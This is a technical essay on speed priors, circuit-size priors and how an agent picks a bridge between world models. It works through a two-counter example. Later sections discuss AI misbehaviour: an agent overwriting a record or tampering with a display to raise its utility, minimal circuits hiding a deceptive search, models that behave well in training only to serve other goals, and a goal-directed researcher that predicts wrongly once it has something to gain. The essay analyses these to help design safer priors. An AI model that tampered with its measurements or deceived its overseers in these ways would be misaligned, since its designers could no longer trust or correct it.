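The logarithm comes from a more general result. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) measures loss by the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. On this measure, a weighted mixture of predictors loses at most −log₂ w more than any member with weight w. Under S_Kt, a program that prints the first n bits in n³ steps has a weight of 2^(−length)/n³, so the mixture's extra loss is at most the program's length plus 3 log₂ n. For a million bits, the second term is about 60.

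Filan and colleagues could prove the same bound for S_Fast only when the sequence isn't random. Counting length twice in effect squares the true probability. For n fair coin tosses, this turns the true probability of any outcome from 2^(−n) into 2^(−2n), so the bound on the extra loss grows by one bit per toss and becomes useless. They suspect that S_Fast actually does worse on random sequences, but they didn't prove it.

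A similar bound holds for bridges as long as someone keeps correcting the agent. Suppose the agent always gives the answer whose bridges have the most total S_Kt weight, then learns the right answer and discards every bridge that was wrong. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight. If A's map is the right one, its weight is at least 2⁻²⁸⁰, so the agent can make at most 280 mistakes. This is a good guarantee for states with a known answer, but the agent could be wrong on every state that nobody checks, such as one with an altered record.

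### The cost of computing the priors

Schmidhuber preferred a speed prior partly because the prior based on length alone is uncomputable. Filan and colleagues found that approximating S_Fast for a string of n bits, to within any chosen percentage, takes time exponential in n. Their method for S_Kt takes doubly exponential time.

S_Kt is much harder to approximate than S_Fast because of its many long programs. After k phases of FAST, the part of S_Fast still missing is at most 2^(−k). For S_Kt the bound falls only to 2/(k + 1), since there could be 2^(k+1) programs of k + 1 bits that all halt as soon as the machine has read them. To get the missing part below one thousandth, ten phases (about 18,000 steps) are enough for S_Fast, but S_Kt could need 1,999 phases, which take more than 2²⁰⁰⁰ steps.

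Neither prior can be approximated in polynomial time. If either could, a polynomial-time program could compute that prior's prediction for each bit and print the opposite. The prior would then mispredict every bit, but by the theorem it makes only about log n mistakes on a sequence generated in polynomial time. Sterkenburg traces this kind of argument to Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a universal inductive logic.

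Approximation takes less time on easy data. If some program prints the sequence in polynomial time, approximating S_Fast along it also takes polynomial time, while approximating S_Kt takes exponential time. The computation is long because it sums over every possible program. An agent with a short list of bridges avoids nearly all of it, since it only has to know each program's length and running time.

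Filan and colleagues left several questions open besides the one about S_Fast and random sequences. They didn't know whether the loss bounds could be improved, or how to close the gap between the computation their algorithms need and the minimum they had proved necessary. They also proposed a more general prior that mixes probability distributions directly and discounts each by its computing time, but they had no estimate of how much computation it would take.

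### Later results

Later work has focused more on the difficulty of finding good programs than on the two priors themselves. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) uses a finite version of the speed prior, with programs of fixed length and a limit on running time. These limits make the prior computable, but nothing guarantees that it is close to the full speed prior.

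Computing Kt itself also looks hard, but whether a polynomial-time algorithm could do it is a longstanding open problem, according to *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (2026). For the version of Kt in which programs may toss coins, *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) gives a proof, free of unproved assumptions, that no efficient algorithm can estimate it.

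Other results depend on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse and underlie much of cryptography. *The program is still there* (2026) shows that if such functions exist, there are N-bit strings that all have a fast program of about √N bits, but no polynomial-time algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding a program even as short as N/2 bits. For a million-bit string, these lengths are about a thousand bits and half a million bits. If bridges behave similarly, the agent will often compare only the programs it has found, which may not include the best one.

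*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys a result about a prior that sets a strict time limit t instead of penalizing running time. This prior weights each string by the chance that random bits, run as a program for t steps, print it. If an efficient algorithm could tell strings with short, fast programs apart from strings with no short program at all, then prediction with this prior would also be efficient.

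An earlier method could take time exponential in the gap between how well fast programs and programs with no time limit compress the data seen so far. For data from an s-bit source, that gap can be about s. The newer method gives the program most of the past data as free advice and conditions only on a short recent stretch, where the gap is usually small. But it relies on an assumption that rules out a class of one-way functions, so most cryptographers would expect the assumption to be false.

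Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, asked what each prior implies about the value of further search. Suppose a system has looked for ever shorter programs for some data, allowing more and more time. Under the length-only prior, the chance of finding a still shorter program halves with each unit of search since the last improvement, where one unit can stand for an enormous increase in time. Under Schmidhuber's speed prior, the chance is close to zero from the start. They add that this is partly an artifact of the extreme running times in their analysis and that realistic times would give a milder result. An agent that expected this little from further search for bridges might find B, stop, and never discover a shorter bridge, even though S_Fast would rank the shorter one first.

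### Averaging over bridges

The agent doesn't have to commit itself to one bridge. It could keep every bridge φ that passes the tests and value a state s at

V(s) = Σ w(φ) × U(φ(s)) / Σ w(φ),

where w(φ) is the bridge's weight. Kosoy suggested this kind of averaging with a simplicity prior, and a speed prior can supply the weights instead.

In the state with a product of 187 and an altered record of 13 and 17, A's map gives a utility of 11 and B's map gives 13. The average is 12.998 with S_Kt weights and within a few trillionths of 11 with S_Fast weights. In a state like this, averaging gives almost the same utility as using only the map with the larger weight.

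B's small weight matters more when the stakes are uneven. With the full-sized counters, overwriting the record could raise the utility under B's map by almost 2⁸⁰. S_Fast gives B a relative weight of only 2⁻⁴⁰, but the weighted gain is still up to 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. An agent that used A's map alone would have no reason to touch the record. An agent that averaged over both maps would overwrite it whenever doing so left the true smaller counter unchanged, and would even accept a drop of as much as a trillion in that counter. A trillion is small on a scale that runs to 10²⁴, but any surviving bridge can have this effect if the utility under it is high enough. Limiting the utility function to between 0 and 1 would shrink the weighted gain to less than a trillionth, but not to zero.

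On the other hand, averaging is less sensitive to near-ties. If someone found a way to shorten A by eleven bits, an agent that takes the bridge with the lowest Kt would switch from B's map to A's all at once. Under S_Kt, an averaging agent would go from odds of 1,024 to 1 for B to odds of 2 to 1 for A, and B would keep a third of the weight.

Averaging also raises the question of how to count programs that compute the same map. D adds a negligible 2⁻⁵⁰⁴⁰ to the weight of A's map, but a map could have many programs. Any program has 1,024 variants that read ten more bits and ignore them. Under S_Kt, each variant has about 1/1,024 of the original's weight, so together they match it, apart from the weight lost to the instruction to skip ten bits. Under S_Fast, each has about a millionth of the original's weight, so together they add only about a thousandth. This padding helps A's map and B's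 map equally, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. A map computed by many different programs would gain more.

When programs are weighted only by length, the total weight of all programs for a string is within a constant factor of the weight of the shortest one, so the number of programs hardly matters. This is Levin's coding theorem, which Scholarpedia's *Algorithmic probability* dates to 1974. It can fail when programs have a time limit. Goldberg and colleagues report that the theorem holds for programs with a fixed time limit under an assumption about how easy certain search problems are on average, and without any assumption for a variant that gives programs access to random bits.

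In a small enough language, one can add up the programs' weights explicitly. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) uses programs built from five instructions and a halt symbol. About 9.8 million of these programs have ten instructions, and each of those is 29 bits long. The paper computes both length-only and time-penalized weights, then sums the weights of programs that behave identically. Someone could do the same for bridges between two small world models to see how often the time penalty changes the result.

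### The choice of machine

B leads A by only ten bits under Kt, so a change of universal machine could reverse the order. If the machine had a built-in instruction for testing whether one number divides another, A might well be eleven bits shorter and take the lead. A built-in unscrambling routine would likewise shorten B. Under S_Fast, A leads by 40, but because length counts twice, shortening B by 21 bits would put B ahead.

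A different machine can also change running times. Levin showed that his measure depends on the machine only up to an additive constant, but this assumes that the machines can simulate one another with little slowdown. Filan and colleagues assume only that the slowdown is polynomial. Suppose another machine needs t² steps for whatever the first does in t. The time part of every score then doubles, from 80 to 160 for A and from 20 to 40 for B. B's lead under Kt grows from 10 to 70. Under S_Fast, B overtakes A, with a score of 540 against 560, although neither program's length has changed.

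A machine that does every computation faster by the same factor lowers every score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. This is an advantage over a strict time limit, under which a hardware upgrade could make the agent switch from C's map to B's.

*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives the standard bound on the extra loss from using a poorly chosen machine to predict strings. With a length-only prior, this loss is less than the length of the program that translates between that machine and a better one. The bound does not apply to untested states, because they supply no data.

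C's place in the ranking is safer, because it trails by about a billion bits and only a machine with most of C's table built in could close that gap. But no neutral machine exists to settle the choice between A and B. Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that it is hard to justify singling out any computer as the most basic. Designers would at least have to fix the machine and the penalty for each step before they see the candidate bridges, because choosing afterwards would let them get either answer.

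## Circuit size and circuit depth

Running time enters the scores behind both speed priors only as a logarithm, whereas a circuit's gate count includes every step. Shalunov (2025), in *Improved Bounds on the Space Complexity of Circuit Evaluation*, defines a circuit as a list of logic gates. Each gate takes two bits and returns one, and each of its inputs is either a bit of the circuit's input or the output of an earlier gate. Because the circuit has no loops, each gate runs only once. A circuit's size is its number of gates, which measures the total work. Its depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output, which measures how long the computation takes if gates can work in parallel.

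A circuit also has a fixed number of inputs, which suits the machine with two counters because each of its states consists of a 160-bit product and a 160-bit record.

### Unrolling a program

Turning a program into a circuit requires new gates for every step. *Revisiting the simulation of quantum Turing machines by quantum circuits* (2018) describes the classic method for a machine that works on a tape. The circuit has one layer per step, and each layer computes a cell's new contents from the previous contents of that cell and its two neighbours. A program that runs for t steps can reach about t cells, so the circuit needs about t² gates. For B, which unscrambles the record in 2²⁰ steps, that is about 10¹² gates.

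Most of those gates only copy, because the machine changes one cell at a time. Pippenger and Fischer got the number down to about t log t in 1979, and Shalunov gives a simpler proof by Michal Koucký. Take a stretch of t cells with the machine's read-write head somewhere in the middle third, and cut it into nine equal blocks. In t/9 steps the head can move by at most one block, so only its own block and the two beside it can change. The circuit moves those three blocks to the front, applies a smaller circuit of the same kind to them, and moves them back. Three rounds of this simulate t/3 steps. If s(t) is the number of gates, then

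s(t) = 3 s(t/3) + O(t),

where the O(t) term pays for moving the blocks. Each level of the recursion costs about t gates in total, and there are about log t levels. Ignoring constant factors, B needs 20 × 2²⁰ gates, or about 2 × 10⁷.

A loop that runs a million times takes only a few more bits to write in a program than one that runs ten times, but it needs a hundred thousand times as many gates in a circuit. Trial division (A) is a 200-bit program that unrolls into about 10²⁶ gates. Majumdar (2026), in *Pushdown Reachability Requires N² Time on Multitape Turing Machines*, shows how repetitive such circuits are. Each gate can have a name of little more than log₂ t bits, from which a very simple routine can compute which gates feed into it. The whole circuit can therefore be described in exponentially fewer bits than it has gates.

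Unrolling gives only an upper limit on circuit size, because a circuit doesn't need gates for work that comes out the same on every input. Suppose B's shuffle only moves bits around. B's program may take 2²⁰ steps to work out where each bit belongs, but the smallest circuit needs no gates, because wires can run straight from the scrambled positions to the right ones.

### Gate count as a description length

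A circuit is also a program in a language without loops, with one line per gate. *The Hardest Explicit Construction* (2021) encodes each gate of an s-gate circuit with 2 bits for its type and 2 log₂ s bits for its inputs, so the circuit takes

s × (2 + 2 log₂ s) bits.

Allender writes in *Vaughan Jones, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the New Complexity Landscape around Circuit Minimization* that "a small circuit is a short description of a large truth-table". A truth table is the full list of a function's outputs.

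This gives a prior with no separate term for length. Each circuit gets a weight of 2^(−bits), and the weights sum to at most 1 if no encoding is the beginning of another. Running time alone can't define such a prior. On a machine that can stop without reading its whole program, infinitely many programs finish within ten steps, and giving them all the same weight would make the total infinite.

Allender explains that Levin's Kt corresponds to the size of circuits with special gates, each of which solves in one step a problem that normally takes exponential time. Ordinary circuit size corresponds instead to KT, which adds program length to running time itself rather than to its logarithm. The program must produce any single requested bit of the string within that time. Under KT, B scores about 10⁶, C about 10⁹, D about 10¹² and A about 10²⁴.

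According to *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (Monroe, 2026), KT and circuit size are polynomially related. But squaring is also polynomial and would turn 10⁷ into 10¹⁴, so the relation can't decide between closely matched bridges.

### Scoring the bridges

A map's circuit size is the size of its smallest circuit, so A and D, which compute the same map, count as one candidate. Unrolling D, the sophisticated factoring program, into a circuit gives at most 40 × 2⁴⁰ gates, or about 4 × 10¹³. The 2⁸⁰ steps of trial division don't count against the map here, although they did under Kt.

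C, the table of past cases, can compare the product with all four million stored products at once. Each comparison takes about 160 gates. Reading out the two primes from the matching entry takes about 80 more gates per stored entry, for a total of about 10⁹ gates.

| Map | Gates | Bits to describe the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| B, unscrambling | 2 × 10⁷ | 10⁹ |
| C, table | 10⁹ | 6 × 10¹⁰ |
| A and D, factoring | at most 4 × 10¹³ | at most 4 × 10¹⁵ |

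B gets the higher weight, as it does under Kt. If these were the true minimum sizes, the factoring map's weight relative to B would be about 2 to the power of minus four quadrillion, far smaller than under Kt. Averaging over the bridges would then be effectively the same as using B alone, even with utilities as high as 2⁸⁰.

B's lead over C may be smaller than the table suggests. *Separating Circuits* (2021) gives Shannon and Lupanov's result that any function of n bits has a circuit of about 2ⁿ/n gates, and that almost all functions need about that many. A lookup table of N bits therefore takes only about N/log₂ N gates. At that rate, C's 10⁹ bits would need about 3 × 10⁷ gates, only slightly more than B's unrolled circuit, so the constant factors omitted here could determine which circuit is smaller. If B is only wiring, though, its circuit is much smaller than C's.

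### Without the record

If the new model keeps no record, B isn't available, and the factoring map scores best under Kt and both speed priors. By the table's figures, C scores best on circuit size because its circuit is about forty thousand times smaller. C passes every test, but it would give the agent a meaningless utility for practically every new state.

More test cases would eventually fix this. Each case adds about 240 gates to the table and none to the factoring circuit, so the table becomes larger than the circuit after about 180 billion cases. If we measure description length instead, one case is enough, because a single table entry takes 240 bits and trial division takes 200.

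The factoring map might also have a much smaller circuit than anyone has found. Lower bounds are very hard to prove, so nobody has ruled this out. Majumdar calls it a central challenge to show that a natural problem needs even slightly more than linear time. So nobody can be sure that C is the smallest circuit that passes, only that it's smaller than the known alternatives.

Finding the smallest circuit that passes the tests is hard in general. The tests amount to a truth table filled in only for the tested states, and the circuit must agree with those entries. Glinskih and Riazanov (2024), in *Partial Minimum Branching Program Size Problem is ETH-hard*, report that Hirahara proved in 2022, using randomized reductions, that this problem is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Majumdar claims that the exponential time hypothesis,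 which says that some of these problems need exponential time, has been refuted. That would make the result somewhat less discouraging, but the hypothesis is generally regarded as open.

### Depth

C, the table, has a very shallow circuit. It compares all its entries in parallel, which takes about eight layers, and then combines the results in about 22 more. Unrolled B has roughly a million layers, because each step needs the result of the one before. If designers compared only these two circuits by depth, they would favour C even when the new model keeps a record.

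The factoring map can also have a shallow circuit. *Nearly optimal quantum circuits for Boolean oracles* (2026) restates Lupanov's result that any function of n bits has a circuit of about 2ⁿ/n gates whose depth grows only in proportion to n. A complete table of factors for 160-bit products would take about 10⁴⁶ gates for each bit of the answer, but only a few hundred layers. No bridge for this machine would need many more layers than that, so a penalty on depth alone hardly separates the candidates, and it can favour circuits much too large to build.

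In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), AI alignment researcher Evan Hubinger writes that a strong enough penalty on depth or running time just selects a lookup table. One commenter objected that this isn't true of depth when the intended function is shallower than a table. For example, a function that returns the last bit of its input needs no layers, while a table with n entries needs about log n. B is another such function if it is only wiring. Hubinger replied that he was assuming the intended function isn't that shallow, which he thinks is a mild assumption for realistic tasks.

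The same commenter suggested counting the time that signals need to travel. In time t, a signal can reach a volume proportional to t³, so looking something up among N stored bits takes time proportional to N^(1/3). For C, that is on the order of a thousand steps instead of thirty. If heat limits how many gates fit in a given space, the time grows as N^(1/2), or about 32,000 steps. Using a large table would then add much more to the computation time, and circuits with short wires would have an advantage.

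Hubinger offers one reason to like penalties on serial time. The human brain has a large memory but runs slowly, so it presumably favours ways of thinking that store a lot and take few serial steps. People generalise well, so perhaps this bias is good. But he adds that it isn't clear we should want it without the many other things built into human brains. For bridges, the argument is most relevant when the old model contains everyday human concepts, since people have to be able to apply those quickly.

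### Bouncing spheres and tunable weights

A speed prior can favour rules that fail outside training, and lookup tables are an extreme case. Hubinger imagines training a model of perfect spheres bouncing around in a cube. During training, most spheres collide only with their close neighbours. The shortest rule checks every pair of spheres, which is 499,500 pairs per step for 1,000 spheres. A rule that checks each sphere against ten neighbours covers only about 5,000 pairs, so a speed prior favours it. This second rule works during training but fails once the spheres mix, because it misses collisions between spheres that started far apart.

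A bridge that reports collisions to an old world model could fail in this way. Loops cause a similar problem, since a circuit only has to include as many iterations as the tests require. Suppose every product in the tests had a factor below a million. A circuit that tried divisors only up to a million would pass the tests with about 2 × 10⁷ gates, but it would fail on any product of two larger primes. Penalizing description length does not favor stopping early, because the limit takes extra bits to write.

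Hubinger replies that the fast rule still generalises to some extent. Under a penalty on circuit size, it should handle collisions at new positions within a region, and enough mixing in the training data would force the model to learn the full rule. He also points out that nobody can implement a pure description-length prior competitively, so comparing speed priors with it isn't fair.

The reply about training data helps with bridges only if the designers think to test the right states. They might well include mixed spheres but not think of an altered record. The reply about implementation is weaker here, because the agent has to compare only a short list of known programs.

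Hubinger also worries that most speed priors have weights that someone has to set correctly, such as the penalty for each doubling of running time, which decided between A and B. He thinks circuit size is the best way to avoid this problem, since it fixes the balance between speed and simplicity by itself. He doesn't know why that balance would be right for the problems he has in mind, but he has no strong reason to think it would be wrong.

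Allender deliberately leaves "size" undefined, because it could mean the number of gates, the number of wires or the length of the circuit's encoding, and the permitted gates can also differ. He thinks it conceivable, though unlikely, that finding the smallest circuit is much harder under some of these definitions than others. Changing the permitted gates could easily matter for a set of bridges. For example, C would shrink by about two thirds if a single gate could compare two 160-bit numbers.

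Another commenter objected that Hubinger was treating priors over circuits and priors over programs as equivalent. They found it odd to call circuit size a speed prior and contrast it with simplicity, since it partly measures simplicity. The distinction matters for the two counters because, without the record, all the program priors favor a map that factors correctly, while circuit size favors the table. The commenter also thinks that intuitions about programs are a poor guide to large neural networks. In their view, the most important factor for a network is how likely a function is under random initial parameters, and neither gate count nor program length measures that.

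### The double descent dispute

Hubinger's main evidence from real networks is double descent. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found in *Deep Double Descent* that as a network gets larger, its performance can get worse before it gets better again. According to OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, the error on new data peaks when the network can barely fit its training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a network with just enough freedom to fit its training data can be extremely sensitive to noise in that data.

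A larger network takes more computation, so Hubinger argues that choosing the fastest network that fits the data would select one at the peak of test error.

The commenter who objected to mixing up circuits and programs also thought this argument was wrong. Double descent experiments vary the network's width (the number of units in each layer), and networks with the same number of layers run at about the same speed. Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler (2020), in *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks*, confirm that earlier work increased width while holding depth constant. Widening a network adds gates but hardly any serial steps, so the experiments provide evidence about circuit size but little evidence about depth. In his reply, Hubinger similarly accepts the argument for total computation but not for depth, because networks with a wide range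 of width-to-depth ratios perform about equally well.

Nichani and colleagues then varied depth. They trained image classifiers of up to 100 layers on 25,000 small photographs, and every network fitted its training data. As they added layers, the error on new images first fell and then rose, so a penalty on depth would have helped only up to a point.

Results for language models also vary. Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, trained 30 models and concluded that width should grow 2.8 times as fast as depth. At about seven billion parameters, their 64-layer model did worse than a slightly larger 32-layer one, by 0.12 nats (a unit of prediction error). But *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared two models with equal parameter counts and computation, and the one with 36 layers was consistently better than the one with 9. So halving the depth of a very deep model may not hurt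 its performance, while cutting a 36-layer model to 9 layers makes it somewhat worse. Designers could still penalise depth over a fairly wide range with little loss in performance.

Even as an argument about size, double descent is weaker than it looks. *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) finds that the peak fades or disappears with suitable regularisation, a common training technique that discourages extreme solutions. Noise also helps explain the peak, and the log of the counters contains no errors. C fails on new products simply because storing four million answers takes fewer gates than any known way to compute them.

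### A search inside the bridge

A penalty on computation might also fail to constrain the rule that the agent ends up using. In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Hubinger asks whether the smallest circuit for a task could contain a system that deceives its designers. Part of his argument applies to bridges even without deception. For a varied enough set of problems, the smallest circuit may search for a rule to fit each problem and then apply it. The fastest search looks for rules that are easy to find rather than rules that are fast to run, and easily found rules are likely to be short. The penalty would then select a fast searcher that chooses its rules by simplicity.

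Suppose a factory has many machines with counters, each with its own shuffle, and each state includes a short log of past cases for that machine. A bridge could store an unscrambling rule for every machine, or it could use a general search to find each rule from the log. If each stored rule took 1,000 gates and the search took 10¹², the search would be smaller beyond a billion machines. It would probably try short rules first and keep the first one that fitted the log. If two rules fitted but disagreed about new states, the shorter one would determine what the agent valued, just as under description length.

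This would only partly bring back description length, because the search has to run the rules it tries, and a circuit of 10¹² gates is too small to perform 2⁸⁰ trial divisions. The search could prefer short rules only among those fast enough to test.

Commenters on the post asked why the smallest circuit would search when it could have the answer built in. Hubinger replied that storing answers takes more resources as the number of problems grows, while a learning algorithm takes a constant amount of time per problem. The commenters seem to be right when there is one bridge between two fixed world models, because the designers can run the search once beforehand and build in the result. Hubinger's reply is more convincing if the agent keeps replacing its world model and needs a single circuit that can translate from each new one.

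*Musings on the Speed Prior* adds that the problem may not be limited to speed, since the simplest search procedure need not measure simplicity the same way as the prior that selected it. It leaves open whether any penalty could make the search procedure use the same standard as the prior.

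## Charging the bridge, the world model or both

The scores so far count only the bridge's own steps and assume that the new world model has already run. An agent has to run the model as well, which may take much longer than translating its state. Designers could count the time in three ways:

- **Bridge alone:** the count starts when the model's state is ready to read.
- **Bridge from raw observations:** the count starts at the sensor readings, so a bridge that needs the model's state has to contain the model and run it.
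- **Model and bridge together:** one score covers running the model and translating the result.

The choice makes a large difference in the example of the two counters. Suppose the new model is 1,000 bits long and takes 2²⁰⁰ steps to produce a state. Exact quantum models can be this slow, since the standard method for simulating 200 particles with two states each tracks 2²⁰⁰ numbers. Suppose also that the machine has a display that shows both counters and worked throughout the tests. A new bridge, E, copies the numbers from the display. It is 300 bits long and takes 2¹⁰ steps.

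| Kt score | Bridge alone | From raw observations | Model and bridge together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, trial division | 280 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| B, unscrambling | 270 | 1,450 | 1,450 |
| E, reading the display | 310 | 310 | 1,500 |

B has the lowest score if only the bridge counts, E if bridges start from raw observations, and A if the model counts too.

When bridges start from raw observations, E wins because it never needs the model. Even if A and B could use the model's code without adding its length, E would still beat A by 90 bits. But E is wrong whenever the display is wrong, so an agent using it could raise its utility by tampering with the display. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is about facts that a predictor has worked out but a camera doesn't show. If a bridge has to start from the observations, its score includes the work of deriving those facts again. If the score counts only the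 bridge, the bridge can use what the model has already worked out without that work being counted.

### Why a slow model hides a slow bridge

When one score covers both, its time part is log₂(T + t), where T is the model's running time and t is the bridge's. For A,

log₂(2²⁰⁰ + 2⁸⁰) = 200 + log₂(1 + 2⁻¹²⁰) ≈ 200 + 10⁻³⁶.

Trial division takes 38 million years per state but adds only 10⁻³⁶ bits to the total. B adds even less, but it is 50 bits longer, so A's total is 50 bits lower, the same difference as under description length. In general, a bridge that takes r times as long as the model adds log₂(1 + r) bits, which is one bit if it takes as long as the model and about ten if it takes a thousand times as long.

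The model doesn't have to be anywhere near as slow as 2²⁰⁰ steps for this to happen. B beats A only if

50 < log₂((T + 2⁸⁰)/(T + 2²⁰)),

which requires T to be below about 2³⁰ steps, or one second at a billion steps a second. With a model that takes two seconds, the agent would wait 38 million years for an answer from A and two seconds for one from B, and Kt would still pick A, by one bit.

Counting the bridge and the world model together also makes the speed priors agree if the model is slow enough. S_Kt then favours A as well, and S_Fast, which counts length twice, favours A by 100 bits instead of 40.

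A joint score is easier to justify if the agent also uses it to choose the model. Suppose another model predicts equally well and equally fast but is 40 bits longer because it stores the two counters directly. A bridge could read them with a 100-bit program. The pair would total 1,140 bits, against 1,200 for the original model with A, and would be right even when something had altered the record. An agent that chose its model first, on length alone, would never consider this pair.

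### A penalty linear in time

The model's running time swamps the bridge's only because of the logarithm. Suppose the score is instead length + λ × time, where λ is the penalty in bits for each step. The joint score is then

length(model) + length(bridge) + λT + λt.

All the bridges for a given model share the λT term, so counting the model's time doesn't affect how they compare, however slow the model is. B beats A when λ is more than about 4 × 10⁻²³, and beats C, the table of past cases, when λ is less than about 950. KT, which adds program length to running time, sets λ to 1, so B beats both under that measure.

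Under a linear penalty, a faster machine changes the result because it takes fewer steps for the same work. But in this example B wins over a range of 25 orders of magnitude, so a change in hardware would hardly matter. The exact penalty mattered much more with the logarithm, where doubling the weight on time changed the winner from A to B.

Circuit size is also additive, except that a model and a bridge can share gates. A joint circuit needs extra gates only for what the model doesn't already compute, which favors bridges that reuse the model's computations.

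The λT term stops cancelling once the agent uses the score to choose between models. At one bit per step, a model that takes 2²⁰⁰ steps has a penalty of about 10⁶⁰ bits, so practically any faster model that fits the observations would replace it.

### Worst-case, average and amortised time

A bridge can be fast in one state and slow in another, so designers also need a rule for combining its running times. *Musings on the Speed Prior* mentions taking the maximum number of steps over all inputs or the average over a particular distribution of inputs. The scores for A and B use the maximum.

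If the counters are equally likely to hold any primes below 2⁸⁰, the larger prime is about two thirds of 2⁸⁰ on average, so using the average instead of the worst case takes only 0.6 bits off A's score. But if both counters hold primes below 2²⁰ in all but one state in a million, A's average falls to about 2⁶⁰ steps and its score to 260, so A beats B. The agent would still have to wait up to 38 million years in the rare states.

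The score also depends on whether the designers average before or after taking the logarithm. The score of 260 uses the logarithm of the average time. If they average the logarithms instead, A's time adds only about 20 bits, because one state in a million barely affects that average.

Using an average makes the agent's values depend on which states are common. If large counters became more frequent and the agent updated its average, it would switch from A's map to B's. Using the worst case avoids this problem, but the score can then depend entirely on a single slow state that the agent may never meet.

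Amortised time spreads one-off work over all the states that a bridge will translate. Suppose a bridge F multiplies every pair of primes below 2⁸⁰ in advance, sorts the products into a table, and then looks up each new product there. F computes the same map as A. Its program might be only 250 bits long, because it contains instructions for building the table rather than the table itself. The preparation takes about 2¹⁵⁵ steps and each lookup about 2⁸.

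If the preparation is free, F scores 258 and beats B's 270. If a single state has to carry all of it, F scores 405. Spread over n states, F's score is

250 + log₂(2¹⁵⁵/n + 2⁸),

so F beats B only if the agent translates more than about 2¹³⁵ states. And if the designers count the finished table as part of the bridge's length, F needs more than 10⁴⁶ bits and loses even to C. Nobody could build this table, but smaller ones raise the same accounting question.

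Hubinger meets the same problem when he considers whether a speed penalty would discourage deceptive models, which behave well in training only because this serves some other goal. Such a model needs time to work out that it should behave well. But if it has memory, it can work this out once and store the conclusion, and the penalty then covers only the time needed to look it up. A slow bridge could avoid most of its penalty in the same way if the agent kept meeting the same states.

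### A speed prior over the universe

Schmidhuber meant his speed prior for whole universes, not for bridges. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, he argues for the postulate behind it by imagining a "Great Programmer" who runs every computable universe. He says that he would use the fastest method in that position, and that any such programmer is less likely to start a computation the more computing it requires. In *Speed Prior*, an undated Serious Science lecture, he compares this to a personal computer, where most of the data generated take microseconds to compute, some take seconds, and very few take days.

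The comparison is reasonable for files, which come from people with limited computing power and time. It is only an analogy when applied to the universe, because we don't know that the universe was computed under any such limits.

Schmidhuber draws predictions from the prior. He gives a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ that the universe will last 2ⁿ times as long as it has so far, unless its early states were unusually hard to compute. He expects apparently random events, such as neutron decay, to come from a short, fast pseudorandom generator. In the lecture, he predicts that large-scale universal quantum computers won't work well because they would use too many computational resources in parallel universes.

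The prediction about decay is hard to refute. Schmidhuber suggested in 2000 that nobody had found a pattern because nobody had searched systematically. But he also noted that the second billion bits of π look random even though a very short program computes them, so a failed search wouldn't rule out a generator. The prediction about quantum computers is easier to test. If a machine used quantum effects to break codes that are far too hard for ordinary computers, that would be strong evidence against it.

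Hubinger objects that quantum mechanics is short to state but very slow to simulate. The central formula of the standard model of particle physics fits on a page. Physicists know many approximations that give nearly the same results much faster, yet we see no sign that nature uses them. The collapse of the wave function could count as a shortcut, because a measurement seems to leave only one of several possible outcomes. Hubinger answers that collapse is only apparent and that the universe computes all the outcomes, which assumes the many-worlds interpretation. Schmidhuber sees no real splits, only different programs whose outputs agree for a while, and he expects us to be in one of those that need less computation.

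The objection holds however that dispute is resolved, even though the speed prior penalises only the logarithm of time. By the standard method, simulating n two-state particles takes at least 2ⁿ steps, so the penalty is at least n bits. A drop of water has more than 10²¹ molecules. Even if each had only two states, the penalty would be more than 10²¹ bits, while describing the laws might take a few thousand.

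This penalty is specific to ordinary computers. A quantum computer can simulate such a system in polynomial time. If it took n³ steps, the penalty for the drop of water would be only about 210 bits. Filan and colleagues allow only a polynomial slowdown when one machine simulates another, and an ordinary computer simulating a quantum one probably slows down by more than that. So the objection is strong against a speed prior defined on an ordinary machine but much weaker against one defined on a quantum machine.

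Hubinger's own reply is that fundamental physics may favour short descriptions, while many things built on it, such as brains, are fast. This may be because computing quickly tends to save energy, so a speed prior could be a good guide to anything that evolution or engineers have selected for energy efficiency. This seems right for predicting what a person will do next, but a speed prior is less helpful for predicting rocks, weather or distant stars, which were not selected for efficiency.

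### Fast approximations can be long

An agent that can't run exact physics has to use an approximation, and a good one may need far more bits than the laws it approximates. Critics of speed priors have made this point in online discussions. Suppose the laws take 1,000 bits, and a fast approximation full of special cases takes a million bits and 2⁴⁰ steps. Under Kt, exact physics scores better than the approximation for any system of fewer than about a million two-state particles, because each particle adds only one bit to the score of exact physics.

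But a shorter program, of perhaps 5,000 bits, could contain the laws of physics and a reasoning procedure that works out a good approximation from them. Even if the reasoning took 2¹⁰⁰ steps, this program would score about 5,100. That is far lower than the score of the million-bit approximation, and lower than the score of exact physics for any system of more than about 4,100 particles. If the designers didn't count the reasoning, because it is done only once, the score would be lower still.

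So a speed prior might select a world model with a researcher inside it. Critics mainly worry that the shortest capable researcher could be an agent with its own goals, which would predict accurately until it had something to gain by predicting wrongly. A defender can answer that deciding when to predict wrongly takes extra code and time, so the prior should favor an honest predictor. But this advantage could be only a few bits, and it would disappear if a goal-directed researcher were the shortest kind to specify.

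Even an honest researcher would complicate the search for a bridge, because the model's state would include the researcher's working notes as well as its picture of the world, and the bridge would have to pick out the picture. AIXI-atomic had a similar problem when its model of the world became a computer simulating the world.

Penalizing circuit size would probably exclude the researcher. Its reasoning doesn't depend on what the agent observes, so a circuit can have the finished approximation built in, but it must then contain the whole approximation, including all its special cases.

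### Detail that nobody observes
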